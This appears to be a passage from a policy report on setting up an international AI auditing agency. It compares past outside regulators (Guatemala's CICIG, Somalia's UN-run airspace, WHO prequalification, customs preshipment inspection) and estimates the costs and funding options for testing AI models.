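The host state and the agency could agree to set up a panel of three judges or arbitrators, with each side choosing one and an outside body choosing the third. Operators, developers and injured residents could bring claims, and the panel could order the agency to pay compensation. It could also hear evidence in private about a model's weaknesses. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission that was never set up, so the agency's agreement should bar inspections until all three panel members have been appointed.

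The agency could instead waive part of its immunity. It might accept lawsuits in the host state's courts over leaks and careless work, but keep its inspectors immune from arrest and their test questions immune from seizure. This would suit a country with independent courts. If judges take instructions from the president, a panel would be safer for the agency and probably for the developer.

A working panel could make the agency's remaining immunity more secure in European courts, because it would give people another way to pursue their claims. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two men who had worked at the European Space Agency complained that German courts wouldn't hear their case against it. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, partly because the men had other reasonable ways to pursue their claims.

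The rules on who may bring a claim against the agency would influence its inspectors' decisions. A company knows how much a wrongful suspension cost it, but a patient who received bad advice from a health assistant may never learn that the agency missed the fault. If only companies could claim, approving a doubtful system would soon be cheaper for the agency than stopping it. Residents should therefore have the same right to claim as companies, and groups should be able to claim on their behalf. The agreement could limit damages for honest mistakes but not for deliberate leaks.

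The agency could address some complaints without paying damages. Since 1993 the World Bank has had an Inspection Panel that investigates complaints from people who believe a Bank project has harmed them, though it can't award money. A similar office could investigate a complaint that the agency's tests had left out a local language, and publish its findings. This would give residents at least some say between elections.

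### Guatemala's invited investigators

The closest test of this kind of shared authority comes from criminal justice in Guatemala. The country's civil war ended in 1996, but secret networks linked to former military officers kept committing crimes and protecting corrupt officials. Local human rights groups wanted international help to investigate these networks.

In January 2004 Guatemala's government signed an agreement with the UN for a commission that could investigate and prosecute these networks. The Constitutional Court objected that year because the country's constitution reserves criminal prosecution for the national prosecutor's office, and the plan collapsed.

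Guatemala and the United Nations signed a new agreement in December 2006 to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala, known by its Spanish initials as CICIG. This time the commission would investigate, and national prosecutors would bring the charges. CICIG could join a case as a complementary prosecutor, a role that Guatemalan law already allowed, and could recommend new laws. The Constitutional Court accepted this version in May 2007, and Congress ratified it in August.

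The UN secretary-general appointed CICIG's head, and its staff included foreigners and Guatemalans. The staff worked with a special unit in the prosecutor's office, and Guatemalan judges decided every case. Ciorciari observes that few, if any, of the foreign governments that supported CICIG would have accepted such a body at home.

In its best-known case, in April 2015, CICIG and prosecutors exposed a network of officials who took bribes to let importers avoid customs duties. President Otto Pérez Molina had been reluctant to renew CICIG's mandate but agreed within days, as public anger grew. Large protests followed. Vice-President Roxana Baldetti resigned in May, and Pérez Molina resigned in September after Congress removed his immunity. A Guatemalan court sentenced both to 16 years in prison in 2022.

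Over twelve years CICIG helped identify more than 70 criminal networks and win about 400 convictions. It also promoted reforms such as special courts for dangerous cases. The International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent conflict, estimated in 2018 that CICIG had contributed to an average fall in the murder rate of 5% a year, while rates in comparable countries rose by 1% a year. By that estimate, Guatemala had avoided more than 4,500 murders between 2007 and 2017. Policing also changed in other ways, so it is hard to isolate CICIG's share of the fall. In polls during its last years, about 70% of Guatemalans supported or trusted it, far more than trusted their politicians.

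CICIG also lost cases. A Guatemalan court acquitted former president Alfonso Portillo of embezzlement in 2011, though he later pleaded guilty to a money-laundering charge in the United States. Critics accused CICIG of exceeding its mandate and of tolerating long detention before trial. Its foreign staff had immunity, so a Guatemalan who thought an investigator had broken the law had few ways to complain.

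### How a president ended it

Jimmy Morales won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to fight corruption, and at first he supported CICIG. In January 2017 police arrested his brother and son in a fraud case, though a court later acquitted both. That August CICIG and the attorney general asked for Morales's immunity to be lifted so that they could investigate his campaign financing. Two days later he ordered CICIG's head, the Colombian jurist Iván Velásquez, to leave the country, but the Constitutional Court blocked the order.

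In August 2018 Morales announced that he wouldn't renew CICIG's mandate, while military vehicles drove past its offices. He then barred Velásquez from returning from a trip abroad. In January 2019 the government declared the agreement over and gave CICIG's staff 24 hours to leave. The UN rejected the decision and the Constitutional Court suspended it, but the foreign staff had already left for their own safety. Morales could then let the mandate expire, which it did in September 2019.

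CICIG did well on most of the five questions. Congress had approved it, the highest court had reviewed it, and national judges ruled on its cases. The government had agreed to it under heavy pressure from abroad and from its own citizens, but the arrangement was popular. CICIG still ended, because one man who was under investigation had the power to let it expire.

Two commissions inspired by CICIG also ended when governments withdrew their support. Honduras let its commission lapse in January 2020, and El Salvador ended its agreement in 2021. Unlike the foreign staff, who could go home, CICIG's Guatemalan partners had to face the people they had investigated. In 2021 the attorney general dismissed the head of the special prosecution unit, who fled abroad, as did many other prosecutors and judges who had worked on CICIG's cases.

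Ciorciari sees a general pattern here, in which a government in crisis accepts outsiders because it needs them, and its power to withdraw becomes more useful as it recovers. Hathaway is right that delegation is compatible with sovereignty because the state has this power. If Guatemala had been unable to end the agreement, it would have had a foreign investigating authority with no limit. But the president used the country's power to withdraw in order to protect himself.

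Ciorciari considers rule-of-law missions an especially hard case for sovereignty sharing, because they need help from the officials whose power they restrict. He expects sharing to be easier in less sensitive areas. An AI agency would usually threaten governments less than these missions do, because it would inspect companies. But AI oversight would become sensitive if the president's family owned the data centre or the security services rented chips there.

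The agreement could make abrupt withdrawal harder while still allowing a state to leave. Ending it would take a vote in parliament and a year's notice. During that year, inspectors would finish any investigation under way, and a suspended licence would stay suspended unless a court restored it. The agreement would continue by default so that a president couldn't end it by doing nothing, and parliament would have to review it every few years. A new government that wanted to leave in good faith would have to wait a year, which seems reasonable.

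A determined president could still ignore all of this, as Morales ignored the Constitutional Court. Other governments should therefore learn at once when inspectors lose access to a site. They couldn't force the country to readmit the inspectors, but they could stop relying on its certificate that day. The agreement should also offer protection abroad to local staff if their government turns on them.

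## Have outside regulators worked, and have they displaced local ones?

Guatemala's president ended CICIG, a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, while it was still popular. Somalia's leaders, by contrast, spent years trying to regain control of their airspace from a UN project based in Nairobi. An AI agency could also fail by staying so long that the host state never learns to audit and license AI itself.

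No international body has yet audited AI companies for a state, so the evidence has to come from other fields. ICAO provided air traffic services for Somalia after its government collapsed. The WHO assesses medicines for countries whose regulators are short of staff, and private firms have inspected imports for customs services with corrupt officials. The cases can be compared by what the outsiders took over, who made the final decisions, what improved, what it cost, and what happened to the local authority.

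### Somalia's airspace, run from Nairobi

ICAO normally audits governments and does not issue licences, but it took on air traffic services in Somalia after the country's government fell in 1991. Hassan and Weldemichael recount in *Somalia airspace and waters' control must be reclaimed* that ICAO and the UN Development Programme set up a technical project in 1993, moved it to Nairobi in 1995 and launched the Civil Aviation Caretaker Authority for Somalia (CACAS) in May 1996. No Somali government had asked for CACAS. Carvalho's 2009 evaluation for the two UN bodies, *Civil Aviation Caretaker Authority for Somalia*, traces its authority to requests from the UN secretary-general in 1991 and 1995.

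CACAS was mandated to tell pilots about other traffic over Somalia and a large stretch of the Indian Ocean, collect fees from airlines, help airports, and train Somalis. It was also supposed to build the core of a future civil aviation authority and draft its regulations. In 2000, evaluators advised the UN to drop the work on the authority and let CACAS concentrate on serving aircraft. The managers acted as if the UN had agreed, but nobody rewrote the project document, so Somali officials kept expecting an authority.

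This left a gap in safety oversight. By 2009 CACAS was not licensing or supervising anyone, and the aviation minister of Somaliland, the breakaway region in the north, complained to the evaluators that it was supposed to license air traffic controllers and had failed to do so. Carvalho doubted that whoever was doing parts of this work had the skills or the legal power for it. An AI agency could leave a similar gap if the ministry and the inspectors each assumed that the other was reading a data centre's customer records.

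CACAS kept a basic service going. In 2009 most airlines that crossed Somalia at high altitude were satisfied with it. Relief-flight operators and small carriers, which landed there, wanted better radio coverage, weather reports and proper air traffic control at the main airports. Firefighting equipment was missing or broken at the northern airports the evaluators visited.

The Nairobi centre could give pilots information but couldn't order them to change course or height. Most of the surrounding airspace had full air traffic control, so aircraft passed from one system to the other at the border. In October 2017 IATA, the airlines' trade body, reported a "dramatic increase" in safety reports from the region. Its *Need for Safety Improvements in Mogadishu Flight Information Region* (2017) describes two passenger aircraft that ended up at the same height and one minute apart after a communication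 failure. Controllers in a neighbouring region happened to notice and separated them.

IATA gave no counts, and some of the increase may have come from heavier traffic or more diligent reporting. But ICAO's own staff later blamed the high number of incident reports on the mismatch with neighbouring airspace, so the problem was probably real. In the early years, CACAS was clearly better than no service at all, which is the fair comparison for that period. But by 2017 Somalia had had a recognised federal government for five years, and a service that could only advise pilots was a poor result after two decades.

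### Somali staff and a slow handover

Hassan, a former Somali diplomat, and Weldemichael, an academic, accused the UN bodies of systematically avoiding qualified Somalis and hiring the rest as "second-class associates". But 87 of the 103 professional employees on the 2009 staff list were Somali, and Somalis had received 88% of the 129 training fellowships that the project had awarded since 2003.

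These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CACAS's staff was mostly Somali except in management and finance. Evaluators had also been urging CACAS since 2000 to narrow the pay gap between Somali and Kenyan employees. Somalis were learning to operate the service but got little practice in managing it. An AI agency could similarly employ dozens of local people to count chips and translate test questions and still leave none of them able to direct an inspection.

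Supervision of CACAS was also weak. Its advisory board and most of its committees stopped meeting because nobody made much use of them, and the quarterly reviews recommended in 2000 never took place. Carvalho wrote that "a level of complacence settled in". Even so, the evaluators thought nobody else could keep the service running in 2009. They recommended a steering committee with Somali members and an agreed handover timetable.

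The African Aviation Tribune (2013) reported that Somali officials celebrated the return of the airspace at a signing ceremony in Mogadishu in May 2013. The service stayed in Nairobi, however, and in 2014 the transport minister signed a transition agreement with a target of 2018. Rivers explains in *Somalia working to reclaim control of the skies* that the government had missed several deadlines and accepted that it couldn't yet meet international standards.

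ICAO and Somalia clashed again shortly before the target date. According to Hiiraan Online's *Somalia and ICAO at loggerheads over control of airspace*, ICAO drew up a contingency plan in 2017 to restrict traffic if Somalia took control, and Somalia consulted foreign lawyers. ICAO cited safety, but some aviation experts suspected that it wanted to keep the overflight fees. Rivers puts those fees at about $7 million a year, while Hiiraan Online's monthly figure implies $13 million. Both sides had a financial interest, because the fees funded ICAO's project and would go to the Somali government after the transfer. An independent assessor could have told both sides whether the new control centre was ready.

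Sources give different dates for the handover. Somalia's aviation authority announced that it had taken control on 28 December 2017, according to CAPA's *SCAMA takes control of Somalia's airspace from ICAO* (2017). The Somali Civil Aviation Authority's own later paper, *Somali Airspace Upgrade* (2022), puts completion in July 2018, and an ICAO notice dates the transfer of management to 1 August 2019. The ceremony came well before full independence. The minister said at the time that Somalia still needed foreign workers and ICAO, according to Garowe Online's *Somalia takes control of its own airspace after 26 years*. A circular from the renamed UN project, Flight Information Services for Somalia's *Air Traffic Control (ATC) Personnel Training* (2018), scheduled extensive on-the-job training for controllers from February 2018.

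Somalia then made quick progress. Twenty-four controllers completed a refresher course in September 2021, and the first eight of them began supervised work the next May. On 26 January 2023, within three and a half years of the last handover date, the country introduced full air traffic control above about 24,500 feet. The caretakers had not managed this in more than twenty years. After six months of monitoring, reports of aircraft at the wrong height had fallen, according to ICAO's *Transition of Mogadishu FIR to Class A in airspace above FL245* (2023).

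An earlier handover might not have gone as well. The UN project had begun work on the upgrade in 2012, and a team from ICAO, IATA, airlines and neighbouring countries guided the final stage and twice persuaded Somalia to postpone its trials. Mogadishu was also far more stable than it had been in the 1990s.

Somalia now has a regulator that uses its powers. In February 2026 it suspended eight aircraft after inspectors found serious safety faults, according to Amin's *Somalia Suspends Eight Aircraft Following Safety Violations* (2026). It also has ordinary weaknesses. Axadle's *Somalia Civil Aviation Authority Faces Scrutiny Over Corruption Allegations, $3.27 Million Discrepancy* reports that the national auditor found the regulator had failed to register $2.07 million of contracts. In November the country's minister met ICAO officials in Montreal to seek closer cooperation, according to allAfrica's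 *Somalia Seeks Stronger Cooperation With ICAO to Modernise Civil Aviation Sector* (2026).

The old arrangement is still a sensitive subject. After a crash landing near Mogadishu in February, a forged letter on Facebook claimed that ICAO had taken back control of the upper airspace. Africa Check's *Ignore Fake Letter Claiming International Civil Aviation Organization Is Temporarily in Charge* points out that ICAO has no power to take over a country's airspace.

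The handover also left a dispute over who controls the northern airspace. Somaliland claims it, and controllers in Somaliland's capital have radioed instructions to passing crews while appearing to imitate the controllers in Mogadishu. OPSGROUP's *Key information for Flight Crew* calls this a clear danger. An AI agency that withdrew from a divided country could likewise leave a data centre operator with orders from two inspectorates. The agreement should name the agency's successor before the agency begins work.

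### The WHO checks a medicine, and each country decides

Countries keep much more control under WHO prequalification. A company that wants to sell, say, a generic malaria tablet to UN agencies sends the WHO a file on its ingredients, manufacture and test results. WHO assessors review the file and inspectors check the factory. If both are satisfied, the WHO adds the product to a public list. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* notes that medicines, unlike vaccines, don't need prior approval from another regulator. By the end of 2025 the WHO had listed nearly 1,750 products, some of them for emergency use, and it carried out 186 inspections that year, according to the WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

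Even with its tablet on the list, the company must apply to each country's regulator before selling it there. In sub-Saharan Africa, this process used to take a median of one to two years, according to an external assessment of the programme that the WHO (2019) published. The WHO launched its collaborative registration procedure in 2013 partly to shorten this wait.

Under this procedure, the company gives the national regulator the same file that the WHO approved. With the company's agreement, the WHO shares its assessment, inspection findings and test results through a secure website that only a designated official in the regulator's office can open. The country's own rules and fees still apply, according to the WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*. The regulator doesn't have to repeat the full assessment or visit the factory, and it is still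 free to reject the product. It promises to decide within 90 days of getting access and to tell the company and the WHO within another 30, as *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains.

About half the decisions arrive on time. Of 123 registrations in 2017, 59 took less than 90 days and 41 took more than 120. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* gives a median of 90 days, compared with a conservative estimate of two years by the ordinary route. Times vary widely between countries. One country decided all 15 of its applications on time between 2013 and 2017, while another didn't finish any within 120 days. The external assessors attribute this mainly to shortages of staff and skill, and in some cases to national rules.

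Later figures may not be strictly comparable. The WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* now describes the target as 90 working days, or about 18 weeks. The fastest regulators take far less time. In 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new HIV prevention drug, after 12 working days of review, and Zimbabwe approved it after 18. Countries completed 198 collaborative registrations that year, bringing the total to 1,712.

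The slow countries already had a complete assessment from a trusted body and still took more than four months to act on it. A small ministry with no AI specialists could easily take as long to act on an AI agency's audit report, and a developer could finish a 90-day training run in the meantime. That is a reason to give the ministry a deadline, such as the 30 days in the invented application.

### What prequalification achieved, and at what price

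A 2008 survey found that 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites this as evidence that the prequalification programme works. But careful manufacturers are more likely to apply, so some of their products would have passed anyway. Inspections probably explain part of the gap, since a factory that expects them has to keep its standards up.

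The external assessors also estimated how much the programme saved the donors who buy medicines for poorer countries. They took the best-selling products, measured how far each price fell after manufacturers from developing countries entered the market, and multiplied the fall by the number of units sold. In their example, a price fell by 18 cents between 2010 and 2014, saving about $208 million on 1.165 billion units. They estimated total savings of $826 million to $1,074 million a year. The programme cost $28.4 million in 2013, so they calculated that each dollar spent on it helped save $30 to $40.

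That ratio is probably too high, because it counts price falls that had several causes as savings from prequalification, as the assessors acknowledge. For instance, the first cheaper version of one HIV combination was added to the WHO's list because it had tentative American approval, and the price of a malaria treatment began to drop a year before the first competitor from a developing country arrived. But even if the true savings were a tenth of the estimate, they would still be about three times the programme's cost.

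There is some evidence that national regulators grew stronger alongside the programme. Zimbabwean officials took part in the WHO's own assessments and inspections, and *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* credits this with strengthening the country's regulator. Zimbabwe is now one of nine African countries whose systems for regulating medicines the WHO rates as stable and well-functioning; Ethiopia became the ninth in 2025. Regulators told the external assessors that shared reports let them handle more applications at once and ask companies better questions.

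Nine countries out of 54 is a modest total for a programme this old. The successes could also reflect good local leadership, since a well-run regulator is more likely to send its staff on WHO inspections. Still, nothing in this record suggests that the WHO's work stopped countries from developing their own regulators, and the national regulator had to make a decision on every product.

The WHO now plans a long-term shift from prequalification towards national and regional regulators. Budget cuts may speed up this shift, because the department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025. If the central body shrinks before local regulators are ready, some countries will have neither to rely on.

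### Private inspectors at foreign warehouses

Importers can avoid duty by declaring a false price or describing their goods as something with a lower tariff, and a bribed customs officer will let the declaration pass. From the 1980s onwards, a number of developing countries hired private firms to provide independent information about imports. An inspector checked the goods at the factory or warehouse in the exporting country before they were shipped. Separately, the firm compared the invoice with prices for similar goods from the same country, according to Rome (2015), in *The Background Requirements and Future of the GATT WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*. The importing country's customs officers still cleared the goods and collected the duty.

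In *Integrity for Hire* (2008), the economist Dean Yang compared government revenue before and after countries started such programmes. Revenue from import duties rose considerably, while the growth of other tax revenue hardly changed. This helps rule out an economic boom or a general drive against tax evasion as the cause, since either should have raised the other taxes too. Yang also found less undervaluation and misdescription of goods, which is what honest inspection should produce. The comparison with other taxes can't rule out the possibility that governments reformed their customs services in other ways at the same time.

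*Tariff evasion and customs corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) found that inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia. The two studies are compatible, since a programme can raise revenue across many countries and still fail in some of them.

An inspection report helps only if somebody in the importing country compares it with the importer's declaration and acts on any difference. A corrupt customs officer can ignore the report, or demand a larger bribe for ignoring it. A ministry could likewise ignore an AI audit if its minister has a stake in the data centre. One remedy would be to send each audit report to a second recipient, such as the national auditor, who could ask why the ministry had not acted on it.

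Neither study measured whether customs officers became better at valuing goods. *Integrity in Customs* criticises governments that hired inspectors as a quick way around a corrupt customs service instead of reforming it. Under the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, members may no longer require preshipment inspection to classify or value goods, so their customs services have to do that work or find another kind of help.

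### Comparing the three

| | Somalia's airspace | WHO prequalification | Customs inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the outsiders did | Flight information, fee collection and training | Product assessments and factory inspections | Checks on goods and prices abroad |
| Who made the final decision | The UN project for daily services, and nobody clearly for licensing | The national regulator | The customs service |
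| What improved | A basic service survived, with safety concerns by 2017 | Faster registration, lower prices and probably better medicines | Duty revenue on average, and fraud in some countries |
| What it cost | Roughly $7 million to $13 million a year in airline fees | $28.4 million in 2013 | The inspection firms' fees |
| What happened to local capacity | Somalis became operators early and managers late | It grew in some countries | Neither study measured it |

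The outside regulators did best where their task was narrow and someone else had to make the final decision. This pattern is weak because there are only three cases, and Somalia had a civil war while the others mostly did not. Still, it fits an arrangement in which the agency inspects and the ministry issues the licence.

### How well the cases transfer to AI

Customs inspection is a good guide to checking data centres. Both involve comparing physical things with the paperwork, and a company has no great advantage over an inspector in knowing how many chips are in the room. The methods also change slowly, since next year's chips will be as easy to count as this year's. According to Rome, most of the customs contracts exempted shipments below a minimum value, which gave importers a reason to split large consignments, much as a developer could split a training run to stay below a computing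 threshold.

Prequalification looks like the natural model for testing AI systems, because one expert body does the difficult work, shares it in confidence and leaves each country to decide. But the WHO is slow by the AI industry's standards. Since January 2026, the WHO's published targets have been 270 days for a full assessment of a diagnostic test, long enough for a developer to do three consecutive 90-day training runs, and 100 days for a shortened assessment.

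Changes to approved products cause further delay. The WHO's *Report on the performance of PQT on key performance indicators* (2024) shows that in 2023 the WHO gave a first response within 90 days to only a quarter of the major changes that manufacturers proposed to active ingredients. The median was 94 days, and the WHO blamed the backlog on Covid-19. AI developers often release a new model less than three months after the last one. If every update had to wait that long, a ministry would have to choose between old versions and unlicensed ones. The agency would need a short set of tests that it could repeat within days, with full assessments only for new models and large jumps in ability.

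The WHO saves time by building on other regulators' work. Where a strict national regulator had already approved a product, prequalification took six months on average instead of 17, according to GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*. An AI agency could do the same if the British institute or the EU's AI Office shared its full results.

Expertise is a harder problem than speed. Many prequalified medicines are copies of well-understood drugs, and chemists outside the company know how to test them. The WHO can also borrow assessors from dozens of national regulators. A frontier model developer's own staff usually know more than anyone else about what the model can do and how to test it, and few governments have testers to lend. The agency would have to hire people from the companies it inspected or accept some of the companies' own results.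 It could partly check those results by rerunning a random sample of the tests itself.

Medicine makers also have a strong reason to cooperate. Donors and large procurement agencies buy about $3.5 billion of prequalified medicines, vaccines and diagnostics a year, and a listing is one of their conditions for buying. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, would lose very little if a small country rejected its model. UN agencies and development banks could create a similar incentive by buying only AI health or education products that the international AI agency had tested. That would affect the companies that sell such products sooner than the developers of the underlying models.

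Somalia is a poor technical example for AI auditing, because air traffic services were a mature field with detailed international standards. Its administrative history is more useful. The UN bodies left the mandate unclear, let supervision lapse and had no binding date for leaving. An AI agency could make all of these mistakes, whatever tests it used. One advantage over CACAS is that a government would have asked for the agency and could insist on better terms.

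### Did the outsiders displace local regulators?

Displacement means that a state's own regulator ends up weaker than it would have been without outside help. The three cases can't show whether this happened, because the state weakness that brings outsiders in also keeps local regulators from developing. Somalia had no working aviation regulator in 2009, but after 18 years of conflict it might not have had one even without outside help.

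Permanent outside help does not always displace a local regulator. The six countries that share the Eastern Caribbean aviation authority would gain little from six separate inspectorates. A country with one data centre may sensibly decide that it would gain little from its own AI regulator. Displacement is a loss only where the state wanted its own regulator or would have been better off with one.

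The clearest difference between Zimbabwe and Somalia is the kind of work local people did. Zimbabwe's officials assessed medicines alongside the WHO's experts and then made their own decisions at home. Somalis kept the flight information service running but had little part in managing it. This suggests that local staff should share in the agency's judgements from the first inspection, but it is weak evidence because the two countries differed in almost every other way.

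A randomised trial would give a better answer. It should cover AI products, such as health assistants, because too few countries without an evaluation body host large data centres. Suppose twenty governments asked for help testing these products. Ten, chosen at random, would get the agency's testers for three years, and the other ten would get the same amount of money to hire and train their own.

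At the end, independent examiners would give officials in all twenty countries the same health assistant with faults planted in it, such as recommending the wrong dose in one local language or differing from the version named in its licence. If officials in the countries that had used the agency found far fewer of the faults than officials in the other countries, that would be good evidence of displacement. The examiners should also check how many dangerous products each group had let through during the three years, because countries that trained their own staff might have let more through while those staff were learning.

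Twenty countries is a small sample. With ten in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or larger. For a difference of that size, the average country in one group would have to outscore roughly nine in ten of the other.

The agency could learn more about training from a second trial with individual officials. It might assign 50 trainees to lead tests under supervision and give another 50 only the finished reports. A trial of that size could detect a difference of a little under 0.6 standard deviations. It would show how to teach people to do the work, but not whether their government would employ them afterwards. Only the trial with whole countries could show whether finance ministries stop paying for local testers once the agency's are available.

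## Who would pay, and would the money bend the audits?

The cost of testing will matter to a finance ministry deciding whether to hire its own testers or share the agency's. Asking a model questions and scoring the answers, as HELM does, is fairly cheap. Testing a model as an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools is much more expensive.

### What a test costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes a standardized test of AI agents that cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, covering nine models and nine sets of tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would raise the cost to about $320,000. Repeated runs are useful because agents are inconsistent. In one customer service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on single attempts to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

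Tests of agents are also harder to shorten. Researchers have cut question-and-answer tests to a hundredth of their size or less and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best reduction Hugging Face reports is about a factor of 3.5.

The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows that testing a model on a small computing budget can hide much of its ability. With 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task, the strongest models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours. Tasks that would take a person a week need billions of tokens. In earlier work on hacking tests, the institute found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so the last few percentage points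 of success are very expensive.

At current prices, a serious test with fifty tasks and eight attempts at each would cost roughly $220,000 to $3.4 million. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes, with a 98% discount on text it has read before. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, the model read about a hundred tokens for each one it wrote. The estimate assumes that ratio and a billion tokens read per attempt, so each attempt would cost about $550 if the discount applied to all the tokens read and $8,400 if it applied to none.

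*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, puts thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year, though it adds that any given ability soon becomes much cheaper to run. That drop in price helps a ministry that tests health assistants built on last year's models, but it helps little for an agency that licenses training runs, because the agency always has to test the newest model before its price falls. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported in June that a full run of one standard set of tests cost $9,940 for that model, against $4,970 for Anthropic's previous best.

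Good test material costs money too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

### What governments really spend

The budgets Dias collected for 2025 are usually cited as evidence of national spending, but several are misleading. Dias took most of the figures for richer countries from CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) and the US figure from a budget request.

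| Country | Figure for 2025 in Dias | Later or fuller information |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $82 million | $10 million in fiscal 2026, and the same in each of the two years before |
| Britain | $65 million | £66 million a year, or about $89 million |
| Canada | $36.5 million | C$50 million over five years, or about $7 million a year |
| Brazil | $7 million | An initial allocation for trust and safety in general |
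| India | $2 million | An initial allocation for trust and safety in general |

The American correction comes from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The Canadian period is less certain because it comes from an encyclopedia article, *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

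Britain is further ahead than Dias's list suggests. The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, reports funding of £66 million a year. The 2025 Spending Review allotted it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, enough for three to four years at that rate. The government promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for the money.

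Most institutes are much smaller than Britain's. In 2024 CSIS found that typical budgets were around $10 million a year and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. That budget is a better guide than Britain's to what a small country would have to spend on a working institute, and it is five times India's allocation.

### Sixty small bodies or one agency

Suppose sixty countries want oversight of AI and can either each build an institute or share one agency. Each institute would do two kinds of work. Common work covers dangers that are the same everywhere, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Local work covers site inspections, tests in local languages and advice to the responsible ministry.

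If each institute employs 25 specialists at $200,000 a year and tests ten new models a year at $500,000 each, the common work would cost it $10 million a year, in line with CSIS's figure for a typical institute. Local work would add $1 million, so sixty institutes would cost $660 million a year.

The shared agency would test the same ten models once, for $5 million. Its other central costs would be $35 million, assuming 100 specialists at $250,000 each and $10 million for security, lawyers and administration. Local work would still cost $1 million per country, because someone has to visit the buildings and write the questions. The total would be $100 million, less than a sixth of the cost of separate institutes.

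Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption changed | Sixty institutes | Shared agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | $660 million | $100 million |
| Testing a model costs twice as much | $960 million | $105 million |
| Local work costs twice as much | $720 million | $160 million |
| The agency's specialists and administration cost twice as much | $660 million | $135 million |
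| One institute does the common work and the others use its results | $94 million | $100 million |

The agency's cost advantage disappears in the last row, which adds $400,000 per country for two experts to read the results. The saving in the other rows depends on the assumption that sixty institutes would all repeat the same tests. If each institute spent less than about $670,000 a year on common work, the sixty together would cost less than the agency.

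So most of the saving comes from sharing results, which countries could do without founding an agency. Hugging Face makes a similar point about the whole field, where developers, academics and auditors each pay to run overlapping tests and then publish little more than a score. An agency could give countries a right to the full results, which a country relying on Britain doesn't have.

Most of the sixty would also never spend $11 million on an institute. If each spent as much as India, the total would be $120 million, slightly more than the agency would cost. For about the same money, these governments could have sixty teams too small to test a frontier model or one team that could test it properly. The small teams would still be better at checking everything else a government needs to check, such as the software its banks use.

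### Five ways to raise the money

The agency would need about $100 million a year on these assumptions. The money could come from several sources, each of which would give somebody influence over the inspectors.

International organisations usually get their money from member states' dues. The UN sets each member's dues according to its share of the world economy, with adjustments for poverty and debt. The United States owes 22% of the regular budget, China about 20% and the poorest members as little as 0.001%. On that scale, the United States and China would together owe $42 million of the agency's budget, and the smallest payers would owe $1,000 each. If the United States and China stayed out, everyone else's dues would rise by about 70%.

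Members also pay late or not at all. By the end of 2025, unpaid contributions to the UN's regular budget had reached a record $1.57 billion, most of it owed by the United States. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a powerful government may not mind. An inspectorate short of money because members haven't paid might have to cancel visits, and would have good reason to go easy on companies from the country that owes it the most.

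The American testing centre, CAISI, shows how much influence a single government can have over an auditor. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April the White House removed the centre's new head after four days, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Dues from sixty governments would make it harder for any one of them to interfere with the agency in this way.

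Grants are quicker to arrange, and Dias suggests development banks, aid agencies, philanthropies and companies as donors to national testing. But donors can withdraw their support. When the network of AI safety institutes announced its first research funding in 2024, the largest annual contribution was $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID for work in partner countries, according to SIIA, a software industry association. The US government closed USAID the next year. The WHO, which depends heavily on a few large donors, cut its 2026–27 budget by about a fifth after the United States withdrew.

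Some grants come from the companies being tested. OpenAI has given £5.6 million to a research fund run by the AI Security Institute, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply up to £200 million of free model use to a separate British biosecurity laboratory. There is no sign that this money has softened the institute's findings. Transformer notes that the published safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses the institute found. The agency would still be wiser to refuse such gifts, since a poor country could hardly tell whether they had affected a favourable report.

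If the agency charged application fees, the companies that want licences would pay for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets about two-thirds of the money for its human drugs programme this way, and in fiscal 2026 it charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. In return, the industry negotiates targets for how fast the FDA works. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI agency under similar pressure might approve a model before finishing its tests in order to meet a deadline.

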